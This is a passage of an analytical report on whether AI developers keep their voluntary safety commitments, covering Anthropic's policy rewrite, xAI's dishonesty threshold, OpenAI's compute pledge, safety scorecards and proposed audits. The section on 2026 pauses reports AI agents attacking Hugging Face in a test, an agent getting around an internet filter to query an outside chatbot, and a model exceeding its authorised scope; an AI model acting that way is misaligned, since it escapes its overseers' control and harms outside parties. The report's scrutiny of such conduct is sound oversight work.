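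That is a reasonable suspicion, but the timing is only circumstantial evidence. The comparison of scores also makes the accusation look somewhat stronger than it is, since part of the gap may come from the extra reasoning time Deep Think gets in any version. The previous Deep Think would be a better baseline. Still, it is hard to argue that a score 2.7 times as high is not a "material increase in performance", unless Google meant only performance on dangerous tasks.

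Google's two answers could both be true if it relied on the old evaluations for most risks and ran a few extra checks. But it's unclear why Google would need extra checks if the old evaluations fully covered the update, and its first answer was incomplete if they didn't.

Two internal records would probably settle the question: one identifying the model Deep Think ran on from 12 February, and the dated results of the additional evaluations. If Google finished adequate tests before the launch, it kept the promise Gallagher quotes, which is a promise to evaluate, and its only failure was not disclosing them.

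### The late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google made an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but did not publish a model card until April. In an open letter about the delay that August, a group of UK parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said that it was fulfilling them and that the model had been through safety checks.

In Seoul the companies had promised to "provide public transparency" on how they carried out their commitments. The text sets no deadline for individual models, so the complaint depends on assuming that an experimental version open to the public counts as a release and that the information should be published with it. Both assumptions seem sensible, though neither is in the text.

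The most useful evidence would be the date Google completed its tests. If it finished them before March, it was slow to publish, but if it was still running important ones in April, it had let the public use a model before knowing the results, which is much more serious. California's law now removes part of the ambiguity by requiring a report with each new model it covers.

### Models that companies restricted

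Frameworks have sometimes changed what a company did. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the tighter security and stronger filters that its policy required for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it had not established that the model could do this, but could no longer rule it out. A company that wanted to avoid its own rule could have used the same uncertainty as a reason not to act.

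In February 2026, OpenAI similarly classified GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity, the first of its models to get that classification. It applied safeguards in response, but critics dispute whether it applied all those its framework required.

Anthropic held back Mythos, a model that found thousands of previously unknown software flaws and wrote working attacks for them without human guidance. The Future of Life Institute describes it as one of the systems that developers judged too consequential to release without robust restrictions. Anthropic released a safeguarded successor, Fable 5, to the public in June 2026. Holding Mythos back was presumably expensive, so it is good evidence that Anthropic took the danger seriously. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic followed its framework, since a company can restrict a model out of caution or fear of lawsuits even when its framework doesn't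 require it.

xAI says it installed filters for restricted chemical and biological knowledge because its models matched or beat human baselines on several tests. AI Lab Watch reported that Grok 4 had no meaningful guardrails when it launched in July 2025. The model still answered a request for instructions on making sarin, a nerve agent, shortly after xAI announced the new protections, and began refusing the following week.

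Nobody can calculate a compliance rate from these examples, because companies announce the safeguards they add and watchdogs publicise the breaches they suspect. Both give little attention to ordinary releases, in which a company tests a model and concludes that it is below every threshold. A mistake, or a judgement that suits the company, would be hardest to detect in that conclusion.

### Who decides whether a rule applies

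Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said in remarks quoted by Gallagher that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to them could force a commercially damaging slowdown. He does not think this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. Outsiders have no good way to check that, and companies with less cautious staff presumably face the same pressure.

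Much of the companies' room for judgement comes from the wording of their frameworks. Google decides what counts as a "material" increase in performance, and whether an experimental model counts as a release. xAI decides which requests test its limit on weapons knowledge. If a watchdog disagrees, no independent body can settle the dispute before the company releases the model, so the company can proceed on its own reading, which may be correct.

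The MASK limit is the exception, which makes the case against xAI much stronger than the case against Google. Anyone can confirm the breach by comparing the 50% limit in xAI's framework with the 71.9% in the model card. xAI released the model anyway. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI had no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a deployment decision, which left its thresholds "effectively non-binding".

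Critics can also use a published numerical threshold to show that a company has broken its own framework, and since January 2026 California's Attorney General has been able to do so too. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June, contains no MASK limit and no other numerical threshold for release. xAI may have had good reasons, since MASK is a poor measure of danger and the new text borrows heavily from the EU's code of practice. Under the new rule, xAI will proceed with a model only if its risks are "determined to be acceptable" by xAI itself.

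## What happens when a company rewrites a promise?

A company can usually rewrite its safety policy without breaking any rule, because the policy allows changes. People who relied on the old text are still worse off. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to hold back models it could not make safe enough, and observers still disagree about whether it broke its word.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force until the company rewrote it, let the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes. The board could approve them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body. As Gallagher points out, state law doesn't stop a company from weakening the framework it has to follow. Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply with California's law, so the state doesn't enforce the policy that the company rewrote.

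Critics object to what Anthropic led people to believe about the policy. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalled hearing from Anthropic employees more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another wrote that people had made career decisions based on it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, replied that there was probably some truth in such claims, but that he had seen few specifics about who promised what. Anthropic also gave this impression publicly, writing in its original 2023 announcement, copied in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fell behind.

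### The policy before and after

The old policy relied on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that grow stricter as models become more dangerous. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) keeps the ASL-3 protections but changes most of the old plan beyond them.

| Subject | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
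|---|---|---|
| General promise | Not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable | No equivalent; Anthropic will explain whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks |
| Pausing training | Pause if a model in training needs ASL-3 security and Anthropic doesn't yet have it | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Models already released | Withdraw the model if even temporary measures cannot reduce the risk enough | No equivalent |
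| Weaker rivals | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones | The strongest safeguards are recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic will not promise to follow alone |
| Theft by governments | Security against state-level attackers for models that dramatically speed up AI development | An industry recommendation; Anthropic promises research projects on security |
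| Public reporting | Summaries of its assessments when it releases a model | A Risk Report every three to six months, which also covers some internal models, and a public list of safety goals |
| Notice of changes | Publish the new version before it takes effect | Publish it before or on the day it takes effect |

Anthropic's explicit commitment to pause training was narrower than its reputation suggested. It applied only to ASL-3 security, and Anthropic had activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, so by 2026 the commitment had little remaining effect. The general promise mattered more because it implied that Anthropic would also stop at the next level if it wasn't ready. Anthropic had never defined the safeguards for that level in any detail.

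The new policy has two delay clauses. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a "highly capable" model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If its competitors have all contained the risk, it will delay until it matches them. Both clauses apply only to a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. A model that could help a well-funded team design a new pathogen, but couldn't speed up research that much, would not trigger either clause.

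The exception for competitors had been growing for some time. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace it to the first version, which let Anthropic loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception to cover any rival about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. This made its commitment not to proceed without adequate safeguards conditional, but Anthropic left the change out of its list of that version's most notable changes and described the update as "maintaining our commitment".

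### Anthropic's reasons

Karnofsky explained the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), stressing that the views were his own. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable probability that a model would cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to build the required defences by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting models so heavily that the effect would be similar. Anyone at Anthropic who judged that a model had crossed a threshold would therefore have done the company serious damage, which created the pressure he described to declare dangerous capabilities absent.

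Karnofsky also doubted that a pause would have persuaded anyone else to slow down. More than nine months after activating ASL-3 as a precaution, and despite a well-resourced randomised trial, Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects companies to spend a long time in this "grey zone", where a company that paused alone would appear to be raising a false alarm.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, put more weight on competition. He told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic argues similarly in the new policy that a careful developer that stops alone would lose its influence and leave the least careful developers to set the pace, but concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen".

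Karnofsky's point about pressure explains the problem convincingly, but it is a weaker argument for this particular change, since Anthropic could have kept its commitment to pause and let outsiders decide whether a model had crossed the line. The new policy requires outside review only when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has significantly redacted the report. Karnofsky would probably answer that letting outsiders decide doesn't help if the required response is itself a mistake, and he thinks committing to pause unilaterally was one.

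In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted, in a passage that Gallagher quotes, that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They argued that investors and suppliers of computing power would not keep funding a company whose safety rules cut into returns, however sincere its founders were. Their prediction was right about the pause commitment but too sweeping overall, because Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, some of which are expensive, and added new reporting duties.

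Outside opinion remains split. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Williams and Freund started out rather negative and became more positive, mainly because they think the Risk Reports and the public list of safety goals add significant value. The loss of the pause commitment still concerns them, though less than it concerns others, partly because they had already thought Anthropic unlikely to pause. They prefer an honest policy to a promise a company won't keep, but worry that competitors will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports.

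### Competitor clauses at other companies

Anthropic's competitors had already made their promises conditional. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

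Google DeepMind set fewer conditions. The February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* describes some safeguards as recommendations for the industry, and says that the company's own adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. That wording doesn't require the company to announce that it has relied on the exception.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) sets a threshold that depends on what rivals' models can already do. A model reaches the critical level if it would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes on Meta's list. If a rival's model already enables the same catastrophe, Meta's model no longer does so uniquely. Meta could then release a model that would have crossed the threshold before the rival's model existed, without rewriting the framework or invoking any clause in it.

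All three clauses are sensible in principle, since withholding a capability that anyone can get elsewhere may do little for public safety. But the company comparing its model with its rivals' also wants to release it, and in a fast-moving market some rival nearly always has weaker safeguards. OpenAI's clause is the best of the three because it requires the company to say publicly that it has lowered its protection.

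### OpenAI's 20% pledge

Companies can also rewrite a promise by reinterpreting it. In July 2023, in *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people and said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the work over four years. In May 2024 both leaders of the team, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team had never received the 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

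In July 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the pledge as a commitment to give at least 20% of computing resources to safety work across the whole company, and OpenAI told US senators that it had always meant the pledge this way, not as a commitment to one team.

The 2023 announcement supports part of that answer, since OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI promised the computing power for one problem, aligning superintelligence, and described this work as additional to its existing efforts to make current products safe. If filtering ChatGPT's answers now counts towards the 20%, the promise is much easier to keep.

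The pledge isn't technically due until July 2027. It is also smaller than it sounds, because it covers a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, before its huge expansion. To show whether it has kept the pledge, OpenAI would have to publish that baseline and the amount of compute it has since used on superintelligence alignment. Fortune's sources are good evidence that the team didn't get what it expected, but they can't show how much compute the rest of the company used on alignment.

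### The pauses of 2026

Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that he did not believe any frontier company would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's. Within seven months, Anthropic and OpenAI had stopped some of their work.

| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training of its latest models by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful behaviour) to prepare them for release | Two weeks; announced 18 August |
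| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | On hold until 28 August |
| Anthropic | External cybersecurity evaluations, and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the training environments; announced 31 August |
| OpenAI | All other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involves tools | Open-ended; announced by 25 September |
| OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved; reported 28 September |

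OpenAI described its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI's pauses came after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Accounts of the September pause differ. Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI's report, traced it to 20 September, when an agent in training got around an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites. Reuters, citing a Wall Street Journal report, said GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

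It is unclear whether a written rule required any of this. OpenAI's 2025 framework required it to halt development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the shelved model, had reached that level in cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on the model wherever that work fell short of its strengthened controls. The framework seems to have had some effect in that case. The other pauses look more like reactions to things that had gone wrong. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy does not require a pause after an incident.

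A frontier company can stop for a few weeks without waiting for its competitors, which weakens the claim that competition makes pausing impossible. But most of these pauses were short, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after restarting its largest run. Shelving a flagship model is a bigger sacrifice. In September OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards, a condition it will judge for itself. It does not appear to have announced a restart by 7 October 2026.

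### Judging a revision

Almost any policy will need changes, so a revision alone shows little. It is more useful to ask whether the company gave notice, explained the change, and replaced what it removed with something equivalent, and how close it was to the threshold at the time. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy does well on one of these criteria and badly on another.

Anthropic gave the public no useful notice when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. It announced the new version on 24 February 2026, and the changes took effect the same day. The old version required Anthropic to publish changes before they took effect, and the company may have met that requirement by a few hours or not at all. The new wording clearly allows same-day publication. Anthropic's list of versions shows three more by the end of May, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) followed on 8 July,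 so anyone who wants to hold the company to its policy first has to check which version applies.

Anthropic was unusually candid in explaining the change. It named the promise it was giving up, and Karnofsky admitted that the old policy had created bad incentives and that the company was responsible for the impression that the policy was binding.

The old policy set a condition for stopping, but the new one mostly requires Anthropic to explain why it is carrying on. Its safety goals are explicitly "not hard commitments". The new policy is still useful, because Risk Reports may tell the public more than the old summaries did, and the board and the Trust must approve a report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on what competitors are doing.

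The timing is harder to judge. Anthropic changed its policy before it had declared any model over the next threshold. That compares well with xAI, which dropped its limit on dishonesty after two of its models had exceeded it, and with Anthropic's own record. In 2023 Anthropic promised to write its ASL-4 measures before it reached ASL-3, but it activated ASL-3 in May 2025 with those measures still unwritten. On 31 March 2025 it had also dropped a related commitment to define the tests for the next level by the time it had models at the current one. Karnofsky argues that changing the policy early was more honest than waiting until the last moment, and that seems right. But Anthropic itself decides when a model has crossed a threshold, and it does so under the pressure that Karnofsky described.

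## How far can scorecards and audits be trusted?

Scorecards are fairly good at showing which companies publish serious safety plans and test results. They are much worse at showing whether companies keep their promises, because most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. An audit with access to internal records could provide much of the missing independent evidence, but no frontier developer appears to have had a thorough one.

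| Method | What it observes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Expert grading | Public documents, test results, news reports and survey answers | Anything the company keeps private |
| Disclosure scoring | Whether a company has published particular facts | Whether the practice behind the facts is any good |
| Framework grading | What a safety framework commits the company to do | Whether the company does it |
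| Event tracking | Individual releases and policy changes | Breaches that leave no public trace, and routine compliance |
| Auditing | Internal records, systems and staff, if the company grants access | Whether the standard was strict enough, if the auditor only checks compliance |

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades whole companies in its AI Safety Index, and the summer 2026 edition covers nine. FLI's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026, mostly from public documents. They also emailed the companies a 35-question survey on matters that firms rarely disclose, such as their treatment of whistleblowers and their financial ties to outside testers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. xAI did not, for the first time since the first edition.

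FLI sorted the evidence into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities), governance, and information sharing. Seven outside experts then gave each company letter grades in the domains they knew about, deciding for themselves how to weigh the indicators within each domain. FLI converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F. It averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores.

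| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Safety frameworks grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had not published safety frameworks, but each got a D- in that category, partly because reviewers gave them some credit for their dedicated safety teams. xAI, which has a framework, scored only one step higher.

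Letter grades make some small differences look important. OpenAI appears to have slipped from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but it scored 2.28 and a C+ starts at 2.3. The results table seems to round every score down, while FLI still describes the 2.28 as a C+ in its text. If all seven reviewers had graded every domain, each overall score would be based on 42 grades, and raising about three of OpenAI's by one step would have kept it at a C+. Not every reviewer graded every domain, so even fewer might have been enough.

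FLI keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how far the reviewers agreed. A company could get a C because every reviewer gave it a C, or because some graded it much higher and others much lower. The published comments show at least some disagreement. On whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others pointed out that nobody had reported any retaliation there.

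FLI also chose to weight all six domains equally. A sceptic would be most likely to leave out existential safety, since it concerns systems that don't exist yet, and no company got more than a D+ in it. The published scores imply that without that domain, Anthropic would rise to a B- and OpenAI to a C+, but the top four would stay in the same order. The ranking of the leaders is therefore more robust than their grades.

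### FLI's own position

FLI takes sides in the debates that its Index covers. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by FLI, that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. A company that disagrees with the statement could lose credit for not endorsing it, which is hard to justify in a measure of safety practice. Another indicator records whether the company answered FLI's survey.

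The direct effect is probably small, since these two indicators would make up about 3% of the overall score if reviewers weighted the ten information-sharing indicators equally. FLI has more influence through its choice of indicators, evidence and reviewers. The panel includes Sneha Revanur, who founded Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, and David Krueger, who initiated a well-known public statement on AI risk. FLI says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, but it concedes that their backgrounds inevitably shape their judgements.

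However, FLI published the grading sheets and company survey answers it gave the panel, so anyone who suspects bias can regrade the same evidence. Regrading by a panel with different views on superintelligence would be a useful check.

The evidence also goes out of date quickly. By the time FLI published the Index in July 2026, xAI had replaced the framework available to the reviewers. The grades also predate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and the pauses that followed, which were among the year's most informative events.

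### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Companies are easier to score consistently on a narrower question, such as what they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of disclosure. The indicators cover how a company built its model (training data, computing power, energy use), the model itself (abilities, risks, safeguards), and what happens after release (who uses it, how the company enforces its rules).

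Seven companies wrote their own reports for the project. For the other six, the researchers searched public documents with the help of an AI agent and checked its findings by hand. They built the agent on Claude, a model from Anthropic, which was one of the six. One author, Kevin Klyman, joined Google in October 2025, after the team had finalized the scores. A colleague independently reviewed his work.

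Two researchers scored every company on every indicator and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is roughly 0.75, compared with about 0.51 for the study of the White House commitments. This is the best evidence of agreement from any of these scorecards. But two scorers can easily agree on whether a company has published its water use, and publishing it is almost no evidence that the company is keeping its safety promises.

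The researchers also sent each company its draft scores, and scores then rose by 9.71 points on average. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points. Giving companies a chance to correct mistakes makes the results fairer, but the final score then partly measures how much effort a company put into dealing with the researchers.

Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) reported as its main result that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40. The comparison is shaky because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and the researchers deliberately made several others stricter. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own page, also lists four companies new to the Index: DeepSeek (32 points), Alibaba (26), and xAI and Midjourney (14 each). The other nine companies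 averaged about 49, so the newcomers account for roughly half of the apparent fall.

Some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions from building its model in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report when the researchers contacted them also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

IBM came first with 95 points, the highest score in the Index's history, and even disclosed that its model had cost about $10 million to build. But that model is small and cheap by frontier standards, so IBM has much less to hide from competitors and fewer severe risks to manage. The five Frontier Model Forum members that the Index covers all finished in the middle.

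The project has also led some companies to disclose more. Eight of the 13 now describe how they protect their model weights from theft, whereas the earlier study of the White House commitments found no information on this from 11 of 16 companies. The two groups of companies differ, but Wan and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to disclosures prompted by the Index. Some of those companies probably had the protections before they disclosed them.

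### Grading the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, who graded the 12 published safety frameworks for the risk-management non-profit SaferAI, sorted their 65 criteria into four equally weighted areas:

- how a company identifies risks;
- how it measures them and decides how much risk is acceptable;
- how it reduces them;
- who makes and checks the decisions.

Each criterion has a checklist. One criterion is whether the framework states the most risk the company will accept in each area of danger, measured, for example, in deaths or economic damage. A framework gets 0% if it never mentions the subject, 50% if it covers it moderately well but leaves important gaps, and 100% if it could hardly do better. Firm promises such as "we will" score higher than vague ones such as "we may consider".

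The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers call their benchmark aspirational, so it is fairer to compare the frameworks with the best of what AI companies already do. A framework that copied the best existing answer to each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest on who makes and checks decisions, where such a framework would score 75% and the median is 20%. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit.

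One researcher scored the first three areas and another scored the fourth, then two colleagues reviewed all the results. No two people scored the same material independently, so agreement between scorers can't be measured. The paper largely makes up for this by including a quotation and the reasoning for each of the 780 scores. It also discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third with 24%. This is an obvious conflict of interest, though SaferAI would also know better than most what earns a high score.

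A company can score well even if it sets a clearly defined threshold far too high, or hires a weak auditor for the outside audit it promised. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't detect either problem.

### The same companies under two methods

Both SaferAI's researchers and FLI's panel graded the frameworks of five large developers:

| Company | SaferAI's framework score | FLI's safety frameworks grade |
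|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 16% | D |

FLI and SaferAI rank the developers in nearly the same order. However, FLI took its indicators for this domain and the underlying evidence from SaferAI, and its own panel did only the grading. Two groups of graders who start from the same indicators and much of the same evidence should mostly agree, so the similar rankings are less reassuring than they look.

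Stelling and colleagues rated Meta above Google DeepMind, while FLI ranked them the other way round. Stelling and colleagues found that Meta described more explicitly how a catastrophe might happen and how it would monitor models after release, while Google relied more on phrases that leave it free to decide later. FLI's reviewers also praised Meta's analysis of threats, but they marked it down for not disclosing its thresholds and for giving its board no power over releases.

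SaferAI's ranking also depends on how it weights the four areas. Google scored higher than Meta on reducing risks, 27% to 20%, but lower in the other three areas. If reducing risks counted for a third of the total score instead of a quarter, Google would move narrowly ahead. A one-point gap between two companies is too small to show which has the better framework.

Anthropic ranks first in both columns, but the two grades cover different policies. SaferAI graded version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, while FLI's panel graded the company after it had dropped the promise to pause. One of FLI's reviewers wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet the panel still gave Anthropic its highest grade for frameworks. Both views are defensible, since the new policy remains more detailed than its rivals'. But the ranking alone does not show that Anthropic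 had dropped the most important promise in the leading framework. FLI reports that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

The differences grow when the methods have less in common. DeepSeek scored more than twice as high as xAI on the Transparency Index, but FLI ranked xAI above DeepSeek. The Transparency Index gives credit for releasing model weights and for disclosing a model's architecture, training hardware and training time, all of which DeepSeek has done. DeepSeek scored zero on the index for monitoring its model after release, and it has published no safety framework. xAI discloses very little about how it builds its models, but it has published a framework and some results on dangerous capabilities, which FLI weights more heavily. Both rankings are valid because they suit different purposes. DeepSeek's disclosures are more useful for studying how a model works, but of the two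 companies, only xAI has published a commitment on bioweapons that outsiders can try to check.

### Watchdog trackers

All three scorecards give xAI poor marks, but a reader wouldn't learn from any of them that the company released a model that exceeded its own limit on dishonesty. The Midas Project's Watchtower, an online log of policy changes and suspected violations, is designed to catch such events by comparing what a company wrote with what it did on a particular date. The Midas Project also questions companies, as it did Google about Deep Think.

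A tracker is the closest thing to a public test of companies' conduct, but it can't be used to calculate how often they break their commitments. Gallagher describes cases at Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI and concludes that companies tend to set aside safety commitments that conflict with releasing a model. The cases show that this can happen, but they can't establish a tendency, because the log leaves out ordinary releases in which a company followed its framework. A tracker can also list more violations by companies that publish specific promises than by a company such as Mistral, which has no full framework to violate.

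Trackers also depend on a few people with strong views. The Midas Project campaigns for stricter rules, and Gallagher reported one of xAI's dishonesty scores as an honesty score. Anyone can find that mistake by opening the model card, and the accurate entries are persuasive because readers can check them the same way. Trackers can also fall out of date. AI Lab Watch, run by Zach Stein-Perlman, helped expose xAI's breach, but according to the Future of Life Institute he last updated its company ratings in September 2025. If a tracker like this lists no violations for a year, that may only mean that nobody was checking.

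### What an audit would add

All the methods covered so far assess companies from the outside. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes sending independent experts inside. It defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous verification of a developer's safety and security claims by a third party with deep and secure access to non-public information. The auditor would also evaluate the company's systems and practices against relevant standards.

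An auditor might interview staff and examine a model's internal workings, its training process, how the company divides its computing power, and records of the company's safety decisions. If a document is too sensitive to leave the building, a few auditors could read it on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. The audit would cover the whole company, because a model can do harm before its release, through internal use or theft.

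Audits vary a great deal in how much they can establish, so the paper sorts them into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Access and reliance on the company | What the auditor can conclude | Feasible in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information that the company provides | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Yes, the best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements | A broader judgement of risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
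| AAL-3 | Deeper access, with fewer assumptions taken on trust | A judgement that covers the full range of systems, processes and risks | No |
| AAL-4 | Enough access to test the company's honesty | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | No |

The last column shows why audits can't yet settle most disputes about compliance. Current audits reach at most the first level (AAL-1), where the auditor still takes much of what the company says on trust. Such an audit is better than reading system cards, but a company could probably mislead the auditor if it wanted to.

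Most outside assessments use only public information and products. When developers give assessors more access, they usually do so under private contracts, and they can influence what the assessors study, when they study it and what they publish. FLI's reviewers found in mid-2026 that almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had offered to pay their outside testers. Anthropic's framework commits the company to having a third party check whether it follows its procedures. The reviewers gave Anthropic credit for this, but one still wrote that it had "no independent audit".

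That commitment is to a compliance review, which is narrower than the audits Brundage and colleagues have in mind. The review would still be valuable, because an outsider with access to internal records could probably resolve within a week questions that watchdogs have argued about for months.

### Who pays the auditor, and how long the result lasts

An auditor whose client can replace it has a reason to be lenient. The paper recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard contract terms stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor, and that people wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. It also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors without making them dependent on the companies they inspect. A separate body would accredit auditors and could remove bad ones, much as a US board oversees the auditors of public companies.

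Many of the people who wrote the paper would benefit if its proposal succeeded. The lead author works at AVERI, an institute set up to develop this kind of verification, and others come from organisations that test AI systems or insure against their failures. They also know the most about what developers let outsiders see, and their stake in the proposal doesn't make the argument wrong. But that stake is a reason to want evidence from trial audits before accepting that auditing will work as well as they hope.

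Keeping audits current may be the hardest practical problem. A financial audit covers a year that has already ended, but a developer can change a model, its filters or its system prompt at any time. The paper warns that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks. It recommends that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions change. Slow-moving subjects such as governance would get periodic reviews, a new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would monitor for changes in between. A yearly audit of the kind that Illinois will require from 2028 would cover slow-moving subjects well but could easily miss the effects of new releases, incidents and other changes during the year.

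### An audit against an empty standard

Even an honest audit is worth little if it checks a company against easy rules the company wrote for itself. Gallagher argues that this applies to the document Anthropic wrote to comply with California's law. She thinks Anthropic designed the document to be easy to follow and would therefore probably pass an audit against it.

Gallagher's preferred model is financial accounting, in which companies don't write the rules that their auditors apply. An independent non-profit, overseen by a federal regulator, sets American accounting standards. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a similar system for AI, in which the government would decide what outcomes it wants and licensed private bodies would compete to develop ways of achieving them. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, argues instead that a law that leaves the details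 to technologists has an advantage, because the technology is changing too fast for lawmakers to know which standards are best.

Ball is probably right about lawmakers, as Gallagher accepts, but that doesn't require each company to set its own standard. Brundage and his many co-authors, including Ball, would have auditors judge a company against regulations and the best practice in the industry as well as its own policies. Auditors could also choose their own measures instead of approving the company's. This would deal with much of the problem if the industry's best practice were good enough, but SaferAI's figure of 54% for a framework combining all the best existing answers suggests that it isn't yet.

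Until better standards exist, the most useful approach would be to publish a framework grade next to every compliance review. Readers could then see whether the company did what it promised and use the grade to get some idea of how much the promise was worth.

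## Do developers let governments test their models, and obey orders to withdraw them?

Several leading developers voluntarily let the British and American governments test their models before release. Most of what the public knows about this access comes from the companies themselves. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut foreign nationals off from its two newest models, the company obeyed within hours but objected publicly. Anthropic has since largely carried out a pledge to let outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI made the same pledge but has so far delivered a much narrower version.

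### From Bletchley to standing agreements

In November 2023, at the Bletchley Park summit in England, leading AI companies agreed that governments should help test new models before release. The agreement set no rules on how early a company had to hand over a model, or in what form. In April 2024, Politico reported that most of the leading companies had not yet given Britain's new AI Safety Institute access to a model before releasing it.

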